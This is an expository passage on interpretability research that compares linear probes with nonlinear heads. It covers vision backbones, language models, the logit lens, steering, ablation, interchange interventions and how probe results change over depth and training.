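On ImageNet, the backbones trained to fill in missing patches gained much more than the two trained on whole-image vectors. *Attention, Please!* reports similar results, with the masked autoencoder gaining 7.9 points and DINO gaining 0.5. Its largest gain, 24.3 points, was for DiT, an image generator whose training also does not reward concentrating class information in one vector.

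On iNaturalist, all four backbones gained at least six points. Telling similar species apart can depend on small details, which may be present in the patches but lost in the pooled vector. The masked autoencoder was 20 points behind DINO on these labels with linear probes but slightly ahead with attentive probes. How well a pooled vector summarizes the patches can therefore depend on the labels.

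The backbones in the table differ in more than their objectives, so Lowe and colleagues also modified a small masked autoencoder in steps to isolate the causes. Before any changes, a linear probe on its average patch vector was 44.7% accurate on ImageNet and an attentive probe was 65.1% accurate. Hiding large rectangular areas instead of scattered patches raised the linear score to 51.2%, but the attentive score only to 66.0%. Scattered patches are easier to fill in from their neighbours, so the task depends less on representing whole objects.

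They then changed the prediction target from pixels to a teacher's activations from several layers. The linear score rose to 62.4% and the attentive score to 72.1%. This reduced the attentive probe's advantage from 20.4 points to 9.7, although the backbone still learned by filling in hidden patches. The poor linear scores of masked autoencoders are therefore partly due to what they predict and which patches they hide, rather than to masking itself.

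### Different objectives with the same architecture

Hackett and colleagues compared four backbones of the same design on 37 photographs of emeralds, which a gemologist had sorted into three grades by visible flaws. For the masked autoencoder, the average AUROC was 0.636 with logistic regression and 0.713 with boosted trees. They take this as a sign that reconstruction preserves information about the grades that a linear classifier cannot use.

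Their control makes that conclusion doubtful. Random vectors, which contain no information about the emeralds, scored 0.474 with logistic regression and 0.689 with boosted trees, a gap of 0.215, nearly three times the masked autoencoder's 0.077. A random forest, another method built from decision trees, scored 0.603 on the masked autoencoder's features, below logistic regression. Hackett and colleagues advise caution about the tree-based scores, and 37 photographs are too few to show how these features are arranged.

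A larger comparison found a clear gap in self-distilled features. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) used FSprites, a set of artificial images of abstract shapes. The probes predicted two properties with 14 possible values each, and the test images showed only combinations of values that were missing from the training images. Coverage is the share of all combinations that the training images included. The nonlinear probe had two hidden layers of 512 units. Each cell gives the linear probe's accuracy, then the nonlinear probe's, with the gap in points in brackets.

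| Backbone | 25% coverage | 50% coverage | 75% coverage | 93% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 0.59 / 0.55 (−4) | 0.67 / 0.65 (−2) | 0.75 / 0.75 (0) | 0.79 / 0.82 (+3) |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 0.60 / 0.67 (+7) | 0.71 / 0.80 (+9) | 0.76 / 0.88 (+12) | 0.80 / 0.92 (+12) |
| DINO ViT-Large | 0.68 / 0.70 (+2) | 0.78 / 0.83 (+5) | 0.84 / 0.91 (+7) | 0.86 / 0.95 (+9) |
| CLIP ViT-Large | 0.61 / 0.64 (+3) | 0.70 / 0.74 (+4) | 0.75 / 0.79 (+4) | 0.76 / 0.84 (+8) |

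The first two backbones, one supervised and one self-distilled, have the same architecture and almost equal linear scores at 93% coverage, but the nonlinear head gains 3 points on the supervised backbone and 12 on the self-distilled one. A researcher who used only linear probes would conclude that both backbones encode the two properties about equally well. The 12-point gain also means that DINO's features are not necessarily linear for every label, even though attentive probing on ImageNet gains almost nothing. Self-distillation may help separate object categories without giving each shape property its own direction.

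At 25% coverage, the supervised backbone's head did worse than its linear probe. A probe has to apply what it learned about each property to test combinations it has not seen. If each feature vector is the sum of one vector for the first property and another for the second, a linear probe's score is also a sum of two parts, and the part for the first property stays the same when the second property changes. Uselis and colleagues prove that if the property vectors are also sufficiently independent, two training combinations per value are enough for a linear classifier to get all the others right.

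A nonlinear head can learn a different rule for each combination in its training data, and those rules may fail on new combinations. It has less opportunity to learn separate rules when the training data cover more combinations, which may be why the gap rose or stayed level as coverage increased for every backbone. The gap in this experiment depends on both how the features are arranged and how well each probe extrapolates. The researchers also chose the training epoch with the highest accuracy on the test images, which may have favoured the nonlinear head if its accuracy varied more from epoch to epoch.

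## How the gap changes with depth, and whether the model uses what a head reads

Each layer of a network computes a nonlinear function of the layer before it, so it can perform a computation that a nonlinear head would otherwise have to perform. The gap for a given label can therefore be large at one layer and zero at the next.

### How a layer closes the gap

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small hand-built ReLU network that closes the gap in two steps. It receives two pairs of numbers and has to decide whether the pairs show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both differ. For the pair *x*₁ and *x*₂, the first layer computes

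H₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and H₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

At most one of these two units is above zero, so their sum is the distance between the two numbers. Two more units compute the distance for the other pair. The second layer copies both distances and also computes how much each exceeds the other.

Suppose each input is 0 or 1 and all 16 combinations are equally common. The table gives the accuracy of a fitted linear probe. A large enough nonlinear head would score 100% everywhere.

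| Label | Input | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ and *x*₂ match | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Both pairs show the same relation | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Whether *x*₁ and *x*₂ match is an exclusive-or of the inputs, so a linear probe on the input is at chance. After layer 1, a linear probe can test for a match, because *x*₁ and *x*₂ match exactly when H₁ + H₂ is zero. Whether the pairs show the same relation is then an exclusive-or of two linearly readable labels, so a linear probe can read it only after another layer.

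The gap can also shrink with depth because a layer discards the label, which brings both probes down to chance.

### Bracket depth in trained networks

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang measured the gap in small four-layer networks trained to track a running state. One task was to give the current nesting depth, from 0 to 10, after each bracket in a string. The networks included a Transformer and Mamba, which updates an internal state as it reads instead of using attention.

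After Mamba's first layer, the nonlinear head was more accurate than the linear probe at reading bracket depth by 6.05 ± 2.11 points (mean and standard deviation over four training runs). After the second layer, the gap was 0.06 points. The table gives percentage accuracy at the "key layers", where Jiang judged that the label had become readable. In the parity task, the label is whether the string so far contains an odd number of ones.

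| Task | Network | Key layer | Linear probe | Nonlinear head | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | Mamba | Second | 99.94 | 100.00 | +0.06 |
| Brackets | Transformer | First | 99.21 | 99.96 | +0.75 |
| Parity | Mamba | Fourth | 99.79 | 99.96 | +0.17 |
| Parity | Transformer | Fourth | 99.93 | 99.95 | +0.02 |

Jiang interprets the early gap as a sign of a partly nonlinear encoding that deeper layers make linear. The drop in Mamba's gap from about six points to almost none fits this interpretation well. The small gaps at the key layers are weaker evidence, because a linear probe with over 99% accuracy leaves less than one point for any head to gain. The Transformer's gap of 0.75 ± 0.22 points is about 95% of the linear probe's remaining error.

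The depth at which a label becomes linearly readable depends on the task and the network. On brackets, the Transformer's features were almost perfectly readable from the first layer, while Mamba's became more readable over several layers. On parity, Mamba's features were hard to read in the early layers and almost perfectly readable in the last, while the Transformer's improved gradually.

### The tunnel effect

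Linear readability can also fall with depth, especially for labels that the network did not train on. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained image networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and fitted linear probes to their layers. In the 19-layer VGG-19, the probe on the seventh layer reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. They called the layers that build up this accuracy the extractor and the remaining layers the tunnel. Adding layers to a simpler network lengthened only the tunnel.

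They then fitted linear probes for ten classes from CIFAR-100, which the networks had never seen. Accuracy on these new classes was usually highest just before the tunnel and fell inside it, although accuracy on the original classes stayed high. The features also varied in fewer directions as they passed through the tunnel, until the number of directions was close to the number of training classes. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels.

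Because these are linear scores, they do not show whether the tunnel removes the differences between new classes or only makes them harder to read linearly. The count of directions leaves out any whose variance is less than a thousandth of the largest, so small differences could survive without being counted. Training a nonlinear head at each layer would help distinguish the two possibilities.

The flat linear scores in the tunnel also do not mean that the network can do without those layers. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's weights to their values before training, the network performed much worse.

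### Reading a middle layer through the model's output

Billa's probe gap subtracts an untrained linear score from a trained nonlinear one. The linear score comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's own readout to a middle layer. If *h* is that layer's activation vector and *W* is the output matrix, the lens gives the possible next words the scores

W · Norm(h)

Norm is the rescaling step the model applies before its output matrix. For the nonlinear score, a perceptron *f* with 512 hidden units adds a correction to the activations, so the same steps start from *h* + *f*(*h*). Each score is the share of prompts for which the right answer ranks first.

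The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B on arithmetic prompts such as "2 + 5 =". The model has 26 layers, numbered from 0, and the lens scores zero at every layer before 18.

| Layer | Logit lens | With perceptron | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.000 | 0.880 | 0.880 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 0.898 | 0.895 |
| 21 | 0.264 | 0.874 | 0.611 |
| 22 | 0.545 | 0.904 | 0.359 |
| 23 | 0.686 | 0.886 | 0.200 |
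| 25 | 0.573 | 0.850 | 0.277 |

The perceptron's score hardly changes, so the gap narrows almost entirely because the lens's score rises. Billa concludes that the answer is first present in a nonlinear form and later becomes linear. The delay varies with the task. For sequences such as the days of the week, the perceptron passed 50% at layer 1, but the lens did not pass 10% until layer 19. For prompts about opposites, plurals and past tenses, the lens passed 10% one layer before the perceptron passed 50%.

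### Predicting where steering works

Billa mainly aims to predict where steering will work. Steering adds a vector to a model's activations to change its output. To steer towards an answer, Billa takes the average activation vector for prompts with that answer, subtracts the average for the other prompts, and adds the result to the activations for those other prompts. Billa measures success by how much the probability of the chosen answer rises.

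Billa tested this on about two dozen concepts with two possible answers each, such as Europe or Asia. In five models, each concept's best lens score at any layer predicted its largest rise in probability, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. These correlations are for the lens score alone, not for the difference between the lens and the perceptron.

Part of the correlation comes from concepts with lens scores near zero, which hardly respond to steering. Among concepts whose best lens score was above 0.1, the correlation was 0.50 on Pythia-2.8B and 0.52 on Gemma-2-2B, but 0.84 to 0.93 on the other three models. Each of these correlations was computed from 9 to 14 concepts.

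Billa explains the link this way: much of the added steering vector reaches the output matrix with little change, so it raises the probability of the words that the matrix associates with it. The lens tests for the same alignment between vector and matrix. In one demonstration on Gemma-2-2B, a vector pointing from London to Paris had no effect at layer 13, where the lens score was zero. At layer 22, it made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

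### Nonlinear encoding or misalignment with the output?

A lens score may be low because the representation is misaligned with the output matrix, rather than because it encodes the answer nonlinearly. If the answer is linearly readable along other directions, the perceptron can score well just by rotating those directions to align with the output matrix.

The perceptron can also learn what kind of answer to give. Gemma continues "The capital of England is" with "a city of", which the lens would count as a failure even if the features clearly encoded London. A perceptron trained on similar prompts can learn to prefer city names, which may be one reason it outperformed the model itself. Gemma's top prediction was right on 65.7% of the arithmetic prompts and 60.1% of the geography prompts, while the perceptron's best scores were 90.4% and 100%. Billa's formula also averages over all the prompts,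 including the 80% used for training. If the reported scores do the same, memorization would raise them.

Billa's logistic probes seem to support the misalignment explanation. They separated prompts with one chosen answer, such as arithmetic prompts with the answer 9, from all the rest. Their cross-validated accuracy was above 93% at every layer, including layers where the lens scored zero.

However, the groups were so unequal in size that a probe that always guessed "not the target" would score 88% on arithmetic, 90% on geography, and 98% or 99% on the other three sets of prompts. An accuracy of 93% therefore shows a modest linear signal at best. Billa attributes the high scores to the 2,304 dimensions, which let a linear probe separate almost any two groups. That would explain a good fit to the training prompts, but not high accuracy on prompts left out of training.

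A tuned lens provides better evidence. It applies a learned affine map (a linear map plus a shift) to the middle layer's activations, then applies the output matrix. On the geography prompts at layer 22, it raised the score from 0.260 to 0.698. The perceptron cannot score above 1, so the probe gap at that layer was at most 0.740. The affine map therefore closed at least 59% of the gap without any nonlinearity. Billa trained this map on 100 million tokens of general text, so a map fitted to the geography answers might have closed more.

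Tuned lenses detected the answers two to five layers earlier than the plain lens, but still later than the perceptron. Billa takes the remaining delay as a sign of nonlinear encoding. That may be right, but replacing the perceptron with a linear map trained on the same prompts would test this directly.

Misalignment does not make the plain lens a worse guide to steering, because steering depends on alignment with the output. For four of the five main sets of prompts on Gemma, steering at the layer with the best plain lens score worked as well, or almost as well, as steering at the best layer. The layer with the best tuned lens score was the best one to steer at for only one set.

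### Readable information that a network does not use

A probe can read information that does not affect the network's behaviour. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a copy of a language model with one added neuron, which takes the value −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. If the neuron has no outgoing connections, the copy behaves exactly like the original, but a linear probe can read the subject's gender perfectly from the neuron.

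The same argument applies to nonlinear heads. If the copy had two unconnected neurons for two independent labels, a nonlinear head could compute the labels' exclusive-or from them. If the rest of the layer had no information about the exclusive-or, the gap would be 50 points, even though the network would not use the exclusive-or. A nonlinear head can also compute a label that the network never computes. The heads for disc colour in Othello probably did this by multiplying ownership and turn.

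A network can also use information that a linear probe misses. In Geiger, Harding and Icard's network, a linear probe after layer 1 does no better than chance at predicting whether the pairs show the same relation, but later layers compute the answer from those same activations.

There is still some reason to expect networks to use linearly readable information. Every unit in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick up such information in one step. Geiger and colleagues call linear decodability "a decent heuristic" for information that a later stage can easily read. However, linear decodability doesn't show that a later layer actually uses the information.

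Earlier philosophical work lists three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property. Probes test only the first condition. To test the second, researchers have to change the activations and observe what the network does, as they did with the board states in Othello-GPT.

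### Deleting one direction and refitting the probe

A common intervention deletes the direction that a linear probe has found. If *w* is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new activations are

h′ = h − (h·w)w

Researchers often take a large drop in the network's accuracy after the deletion as evidence that the network depends on the label, and a drop near zero as evidence that it does not. Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the information about the label from the layer.

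In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang tested this assumption by training new linear probes on the altered activations. On the Transformer's first layer, accuracy for bracket depth was 1.000 before and after the deletion. On Mamba's last layer, accuracy for parity was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. In 58 of 60 combinations of task, network and training run, accuracy stayed within 0.02 of its original value.

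Jiang explains this with a layer that stores a label *y* twice, as *h* = (*y*, *y*). If the probe uses the first coordinate, the deletion leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can read *y* from the second. A network that reads the first coordinate will then fail even though the label is still available, while one that reads the second will succeed even though it depends on the label, so neither result shows whether the network needs *y*.

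A stronger test, called iterative nullspace projection, is to delete a direction, fit a new probe, delete its direction too, and repeat until linear probes fall to chance or reach a set limit. Jiang compared its effect with that of deleting the same number of random directions, because removing many directions can damage a network regardless of what they encode.

On parity and on a task that tracks a series of permutations, Jiang reports that deleting one direction reduced the network's accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. However, an appendix lists drops of 19% and 32% for two of the parity networks, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Deleting the whole set of directions removed between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while deleting random sets of the same size removed at most 3.9%. In seven of the ten, some runs reached the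 limit of 100 directions before the probe fell to chance, so a complete deletion might have removed more.

In one Mamba run on parity, Jiang deleted 23 directions from the network's last layer. A new linear probe then scored 51.4%, close to chance, but the network still solved the task. This is puzzling because only a normalization step and the output layer come after that layer. A nonlinear head trained on the altered activations could show whether the label survived in a form that linear probes miss.

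The probe was also most accurate at a different layer from the one where deleting a direction did the most damage. In a pretrained Pythia model fine-tuned on brackets, probe accuracy peaked at layer 11, but deleting a direction caused the largest drop, 30.2 points, at layer 7. In a pretrained Mamba model, deleting the probe's direction caused a drop of 0.7 points at layer 23, where the probe was most accurate, and 46.3 points at layer 19.

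### Swapping information between inputs

A researcher can also replace information with information from another input instead of deleting it. Adding 27 and 64 digit by digit requires carrying a one from the units to the tens, while adding 18 and 11 requires no carry. If a language model stores the carry in some part of a layer, copying that part from its run on 18 + 11 into its run on 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

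Single neurons rarely store such variables neatly. Researchers therefore train an invertible function, called an alignment map, to convert the activations into new coordinates, then swap one or more of those coordinates and convert the result back. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained to compare two pairs, no set of individual neurons matched the expected algorithm, but a rotation of the activations revealed it.

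The choice of map raises the same problem as the choice between linear and nonlinear probes. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be any invertible function, researchers can match any network to any algorithm for its task. The proof assumes, among other things, that the network solves the task, that different inputs always give different activations, and that some activations at each layer lead to each possible output. In effect, the map can act as a lookup table that pairs each combination of inputs with activations that produce the required answer.

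In their experiments, flexible maps succeeded even on networks that could not do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Using a nonlinear map to swap the variable that represents the order of the names gave the expected result every time in untrained Pythia models. This does not show that a model with random weights had implemented the algorithm.

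One reply is that such maps may not generalize. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but a researcher may not be able to learn it from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test sentences, the nonlinear map performed badly on the test sentences. Comparing against an untrained backbone also helps, as it does with probes.

Another reply is to allow only linear maps. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their scores rose roughly as the model's own ability did. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear representations, but that they cannot justify the intuition formally. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a nonlinearly represented causal variable in a pretrained large language model. This is only weak evidence that no such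 variables exist, and so that a restriction to linear maps loses little, because, as they also note, much of the research looks only for linear structure.

Linear maps can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues looked for a rule that English does not have, under which a masculine subject takes a singular verb ("the man is") and a feminine subject takes a plural one ("the woman are"). They found a linear map for Pythia-1B that let them change the verb's number by swapping the subject's gender. The map combined a direction that separates the genders with an unrelated direction that controls the verb.

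They argue that the same thing happened with the carry in Llama-3.1-8B. Swaps through a linear map changed the tens digit as expected, but deleting the two directions involved lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs left it at 99.12%, with a standard deviation of 0.13. This is good evidence that Llama can add without those two directions, but by the argument in *Refit the Probe*, the carry could also be stored in other directions, so the result does not show that Llama can add without a carry.

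The geometry provides a further check. In both suspect cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output. For real subject-verb agreement, the two directions could line up, and the activations for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

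## How probe results change over training

Weight updates during training can open or close the gap between linear and nonlinear probe accuracy, just as successive layers can. Researchers track this change by saving copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at chosen points in training and probing each one.

### Fresh probes at every checkpoint

At each checkpoint, the researcher runs the same inputs through the network, stores the features, and trains a linear probe and a nonlinear head from scratch. Reusing an old probe would give misleading results because later updates can change the direction in feature space that encodes a label. The old probe would then fail even if a new linear probe could predict the label perfectly.

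The labels, the data split and the amount of tuning should stay the same at every checkpoint. The tuned settings may differ, because activations can grow during training and a learning rate that suits small activations may not suit large ones. The series should start at step 0, because that checkpoint supplies the untrained-backbone baseline.

Researchers also have to decide which layer to probe. Keeping the layer fixed makes the checkpoints comparable, but a label can become readable in a different layer as training proceeds, so it is safer to report several layers. Other fixed settings can favour early or late checkpoints. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) compares seven pretraining checkpoints of the language model OLMo 3 32B with the released model. It tests whether a linear probe, and the model itself, can identify which of nine sentences the researchers injected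 into the activations. The researchers used the same injection layer and strength at every checkpoint, but they chose the settings that made the released model's answers most accurate, so these may suit the early checkpoints less well.

### Four patterns in the two scores

The table gives invented scores for a yes-or-no label with a chance accuracy of 50%. Each cell gives the linear probe's accuracy, then the nonlinear head's, in percent.

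| Pattern (invented example) | Step 0 | Step 1,000 | Step 10,000 | Step 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores rise together | 52 / 52 | 66 / 67 | 82 / 83 | 93 / 93 |
| The head rises first and the linear probe catches up | 52 / 53 | 56 / 79 | 78 / 90 | 92 / 93 |
| The head falls to the linear probe's level | 60 / 76 | 61 / 75 | 61 / 67 | 60 / 61 |
| The linear probe peaks and then declines | 55 / 57 | 84 / 86 | 74 / 85 | 62 / 84 |

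If linear and nonlinear probe accuracy rise together, training has made the label easier for both probes to predict, and no checkpoint shows a stage when only the nonlinear probe could predict it. Such a stage could still have occurred between checkpoints, so checkpoints need to be close together where accuracy changes fastest.

If the nonlinear probe's accuracy rises before the linear probe's, a small nonlinear computation would have made the label linearly readable from the features at step 1,000, and the network later learned to do that computation itself. The network may not yet have represented the label at that step, however. It may have represented two simpler labels linearly, and the probe may have multiplied them, as the nonlinear probes for disc colour in Othello probably did.

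The gap shrinks from 16 points to 1 because the nonlinear head's accuracy falls, without any improvement in the linear probe. Training either removed the extra information that the head had extracted or rearranged it so that the head could no longer extract it. A plot of the gap alone would make this look similar to a case in which the linear probe improved.

In the table, the linear probe's accuracy peaks and then declines while the head's stays at about 85%, so the label is still in the features but has become harder to read linearly. If the head's accuracy had fallen too, training might have removed the label or hidden it from both probes. A researcher with only the linear scores could not distinguish these cases.

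Few studies measure both linear and nonlinear probe accuracy over the course of training. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* compares the two kinds of probe, but only on finished models. Li and colleagues probed Othello-GPT before and after training, and the gap for disc colour was larger after training. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues tested masked autoencoders after two lengths of pretraining, and the gap on the large backbone was smaller after the longer pretraining. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026) compares linear and nonlinear probes at many checkpoints, although its nonlinear probe is not a standard head. Most other studies of training use only one kind of probe.

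### Linear readability during language-model pretraining

Some labels become linearly readable very early in pretraining. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained linear probes on OLMo-2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, using checkpoints from every 1,000 steps between step 0 and step 36,000. One task was to distinguish morally loaded sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman", from neutral ones, such as "She greeted the woman". Average accuracy across the model's 16 layers was about 95% by step 4,000 and hardly changed afterwards.

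Once a linear probe reaches 95% accuracy, a nonlinear probe can add at most five points. The gap would therefore have stayed small for the remaining 32,000 steps no matter how much the features changed. Qian and colleagues had earlier used linear probes on 360 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model, and Reblitz-Richardson argues that their method has the same limitation.

Other labels took longer to become readable. The moral words became readable at about step 1,000, positive and negative sentiment at 2,000, and grammatical errors at 6,000. Reblitz-Richardson also wrote pairs whose moral meaning depends on several words, such as "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today" and the same sentence with "humiliate" instead of "protect". These became readable at about step 5,000, with a range of 4,000 to 7,000 across random seeds.

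The order of onset partly reflects how easily the label can be predicted from single words. Even on the pairs that depend on context, a classifier using only individual words was 63% accurate. Reblitz-Richardson therefore trained probes on three types of sentence and tested them on a fourth that shared almost none of the changed words. The probes still worked, and this result gives better evidence than the onset times do that the features encode more than particular words.

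To detect changes after accuracy has levelled off, Reblitz-Richardson adds random noise to the test features and records how much the trained probe can tolerate:

σ* = smallest σ in {0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10} at which accuracy falls below 60%

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each activation. A probe tolerates more noise if the classes are far apart or if many activations carry the same information. By this measure, late layers at first seemed much more robust than early ones, and robustness seemed to keep changing long after accuracy had levelled off.

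Most of this came from the scale of the activations, which were about eight times as large in late layers as in early ones, so the same noise disturbed them less. After Reblitz-Richardson scaled the noise to each layer's activations, the ratio between late and early layers fell from 7–15 to about 2, and the change after step 4,000 largely disappeared. Reblitz-Richardson recommends unscaled noise for comparisons within a layer, but a layer's scale can also change between checkpoints, so comparisons over training need scaled noise too.

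### A truth direction that appears late

Linear readability can also appear suddenly, long after a network has learned the relevant facts. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained small Transformers on sequences made of a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. Both attributes were correct in 99% of the sequences and random in the rest. A wrong first attribute therefore meant that the second was random too, and a network that detected the error could make better predictions.

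A one-layer network memorized the facts within about 1,000 training batches. It then predicted the memorized attribute with near certainty, even after a false statement. A linear probe could not separate true statements from false ones until about batch 7,500, when its score rose abruptly. At about the same time, the network's predictions after false statements became less confident. Small Transformers trained on factual sentences in English went through the same two phases.

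When Ravfogel and colleagues made false statements rarer, truth became linearly readable later in training, and when they removed false statements entirely, it never did. This makes sense because a network gains little from detecting something that almost never happens.

Their analysis of a simplified network shows how normalization can turn a nonlinear arrangement into a linear one. When the attribute matches the subject, parts of the layer's output cancel, so true statements produce shorter vectors than false ones. The vectors' directions depend on the fact, and no plane separates the short vectors from the long ones, just as no line separates a cluster from the ring around it. The network then divides each vector by its length.

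Suppose every vector has a component of 1 along some fixed direction, and true statements have vectors of length 2 and false ones of length 4. After normalization, the component is 0.5 for true statements and 0.25 for false ones, so a linear probe can separate them. In the trained one-layer network, linear probes were likewise at chance before the normalization step and succeeded after it.

Ravfogel and colleagues did not train any nonlinear heads. A head that could compute a vector's length should read truth before normalization, so the gap between linear and nonlinear accuracy would be large before normalization and almost zero just after it. Running such a head at every checkpoint would also show whether truth was already nonlinearly readable between batches 1,000 and 7,500. The researchers describe their mechanism as one possible route to a truth direction and do not expect large language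 models to work in exactly the same way.

### Grokking and the network's own readout

In grokking, a network soon fits its training examples but stays near chance on test examples, until its test accuracy jumps much later. The jump makes it look as if the network suddenly discovered useful features. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, tested this by dividing the network into two parts:

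f(x) = W φ(x)

The encoder φ is everything up to the last hidden layer, and the readout *W* is the final matrix that turns the features into class scores. Test accuracy depends on both, so it can stay low while the encoder improves.

They trained perceptrons and Transformers on three tasks known to produce grokking. In modular addition, the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. In permutation composition, it combines two reorderings of five items, with 120 possible answers. In sparse parity, it receives 40 values of ±1 and must give the product of three of them without being told which three.

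At each checkpoint, a linear probe was fitted to the encoder's features, using the network's training examples and a strong penalty on large weights. If the probe is more accurate than the network on test examples, the features can support a better readout than the network's own.

They also measured how robustly planes separate the classes. They projected the features of two classes onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions and checked whether a plane still separated the classes. The critical dimension is roughly the number of dimensions at which a plane separates them half the time, so a lower value means the classes are easier to separate.

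The critical dimension can change even when the best linear accuracy does not. Suppose the centres of two clouds of points lie apart along one axis, and both clouds then stretch equally along a perpendicular axis. The best separating plane is as accurate as before, but most random projections now mix the clouds, so the critical dimension rises.

During grokking, the critical dimension fell gradually. Across the tasks and networks, 20% to 80% of its total fall on training examples and 5% to 50% of its total fall on test examples came before test accuracy began to jump. This contradicts a strict version of an earlier account by Kumar and colleagues, in which the features stay almost fixed until the jump. But a late change in the features still describes the cases where only about 5% of the fall on test examples came early fairly well.

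Chou and colleagues also found that the readout was learning in a direction that favoured the training examples. They measured how closely the features matched the labels, separately for training and test examples. The difference was usually largest after training accuracy reached 100% and before test accuracy began to jump, and it shrank as test accuracy rose. It was much smaller in networks trained with settings that did not produce grokking.

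In one reported case of grokking on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, researchers multiplied the network's initial weights by more than four and used only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Before the jump in test accuracy, the linear probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose, so training was making the features worse. The network's accuracy also dropped much more from training to test images than the probe's did, which suggests that the readout had overfitted.

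With standard initial weights and more data, the delay and these warning signs disappeared. Chou and colleagues conclude that the late jump came from a poorly fitted readout on deteriorating features, not from the network learning better features late in training. They also note that the network ended at about 80% test accuracy, while a support vector machine, a standard linear or kernel classifier, can reach nearly 98%. If that figure comes from the full training set, part of the difference is due to the network's smaller training sample.

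Chou and colleagues call the difference in accuracy between the linear probe and the network a "linear-probe gap". Both the probe and the network's readout are linear functions of the same features, so this gap measures how well the readout suits the features. It cannot show whether the features contain anything that only a nonlinear head could extract.

The gap between trained linear and nonlinear probes would be hard to measure on these tasks. The nonlinear probe would learn from the same limited examples as the network, and it might also memorize them long before it found the rule. On the untrained features for sparse parity, it would have to find the right set of three inputs among 9,880 possible sets. A low score might therefore mean only that the probe needed more data or training.

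### Networks that memorize wrong labels

The readout can also become worse than the features when some training labels are wrong. Ketha and Ramaswamy trained perceptrons, convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18 on image datasets with some labels randomly replaced. If 80% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are replaced, 28% are correct, because 20% are unchanged and another 8% get the right class by chance. Among the images of any one class, each wrong label appears about 8% of the time, so the correct label is still the most common. A probe can therefore learn the true classes from the corrupted labels.

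They trained probes on the corrupted labels from epoch 0 onwards and scored them on correctly labelled test images. Their nonlinear probe, MASC, finds a flat subspace for each class that contains 99% of the variation in that class's features. It assigns a new image to the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with the image's feature vector *h*. The researchers prove that this is the same as choosing the class with the highest value of

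(h·p₁)² + … + (h·pₖ)²

The vectors *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are perpendicular, have length 1 and span the class's subspace. MASC is a quadratic classifier because its score contains squares of the features.

For comparison, they designed a linear probe called VeLPIC, which replaces each subspace with a single vector along its main direction and chooses the class whose vector gives the largest product with *h*. They also trained an ordinary logistic regression.

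The networks' test accuracy peaked early, then fell as they memorized the wrong labels. In most networks, MASC's accuracy rose at the same rate as the network's, but in the best layers it fell less after the peak and levelled off higher. The features kept information about the true classes that the networks' answers no longer reflected. Ketha and Ramaswamy call this latent generalization.

A linear probe could often recover this information. VeLPIC did better than MASC in many layers, especially when most of the labels were wrong. The clearest exception was two early layers of ResNet-18, where MASC did much better.

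When many labels were wrong, MASC was already more accurate in those layers at epoch 0, before any training, than the network ever became. In the earliest layer, MASC's accuracy hardly changed during training. This suggests that its advantage in those layers came mostly from structure that was already in the images or produced by the architecture, and that training added little.

These comparisons are imperfect measures of the gap. MASC's formula has no linear terms, so it cannot reproduce every linear probe and could be less accurate than one even with unlimited data. The probes also learn from the labels in different ways. Logistic regression could have produced the same weights as VeLPIC, but late in the network's training it almost always did worse when many labels were wrong. Ketha and Ramaswamy suspect this is because logistic regression is trained to fit the wrong labels, while VeLPIC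 and MASC only summarize the features of each class. Whether the nonlinear probe is more accurate can therefore depend on which linear probe it is compared with.

VeLPIC on the last hidden layer has the same form as the network's own readout, so Ketha and Ramaswamy could replace the readout's weights with VeLPIC's class vectors and set its offsets to zero. The network then made the same predictions as the probe. Late in training, this usually improved the network's test accuracy without any further training. But ResNet-18 often became less accurate, because none of the probes did better than the network on its later layers. The same replacement is not possible with MASC, because a linear readout cannot square its inputs.

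When the researchers replaced the readout at epoch 40 and continued training on the wrong labels for 60 epochs, the improvement in test accuracy often did not last. A perceptron trained on CIFAR-10 with 80% of the labels replaced ended up less accurate than it would have been with its original readout. Each of these results comes from a single run.

### Neural collapse

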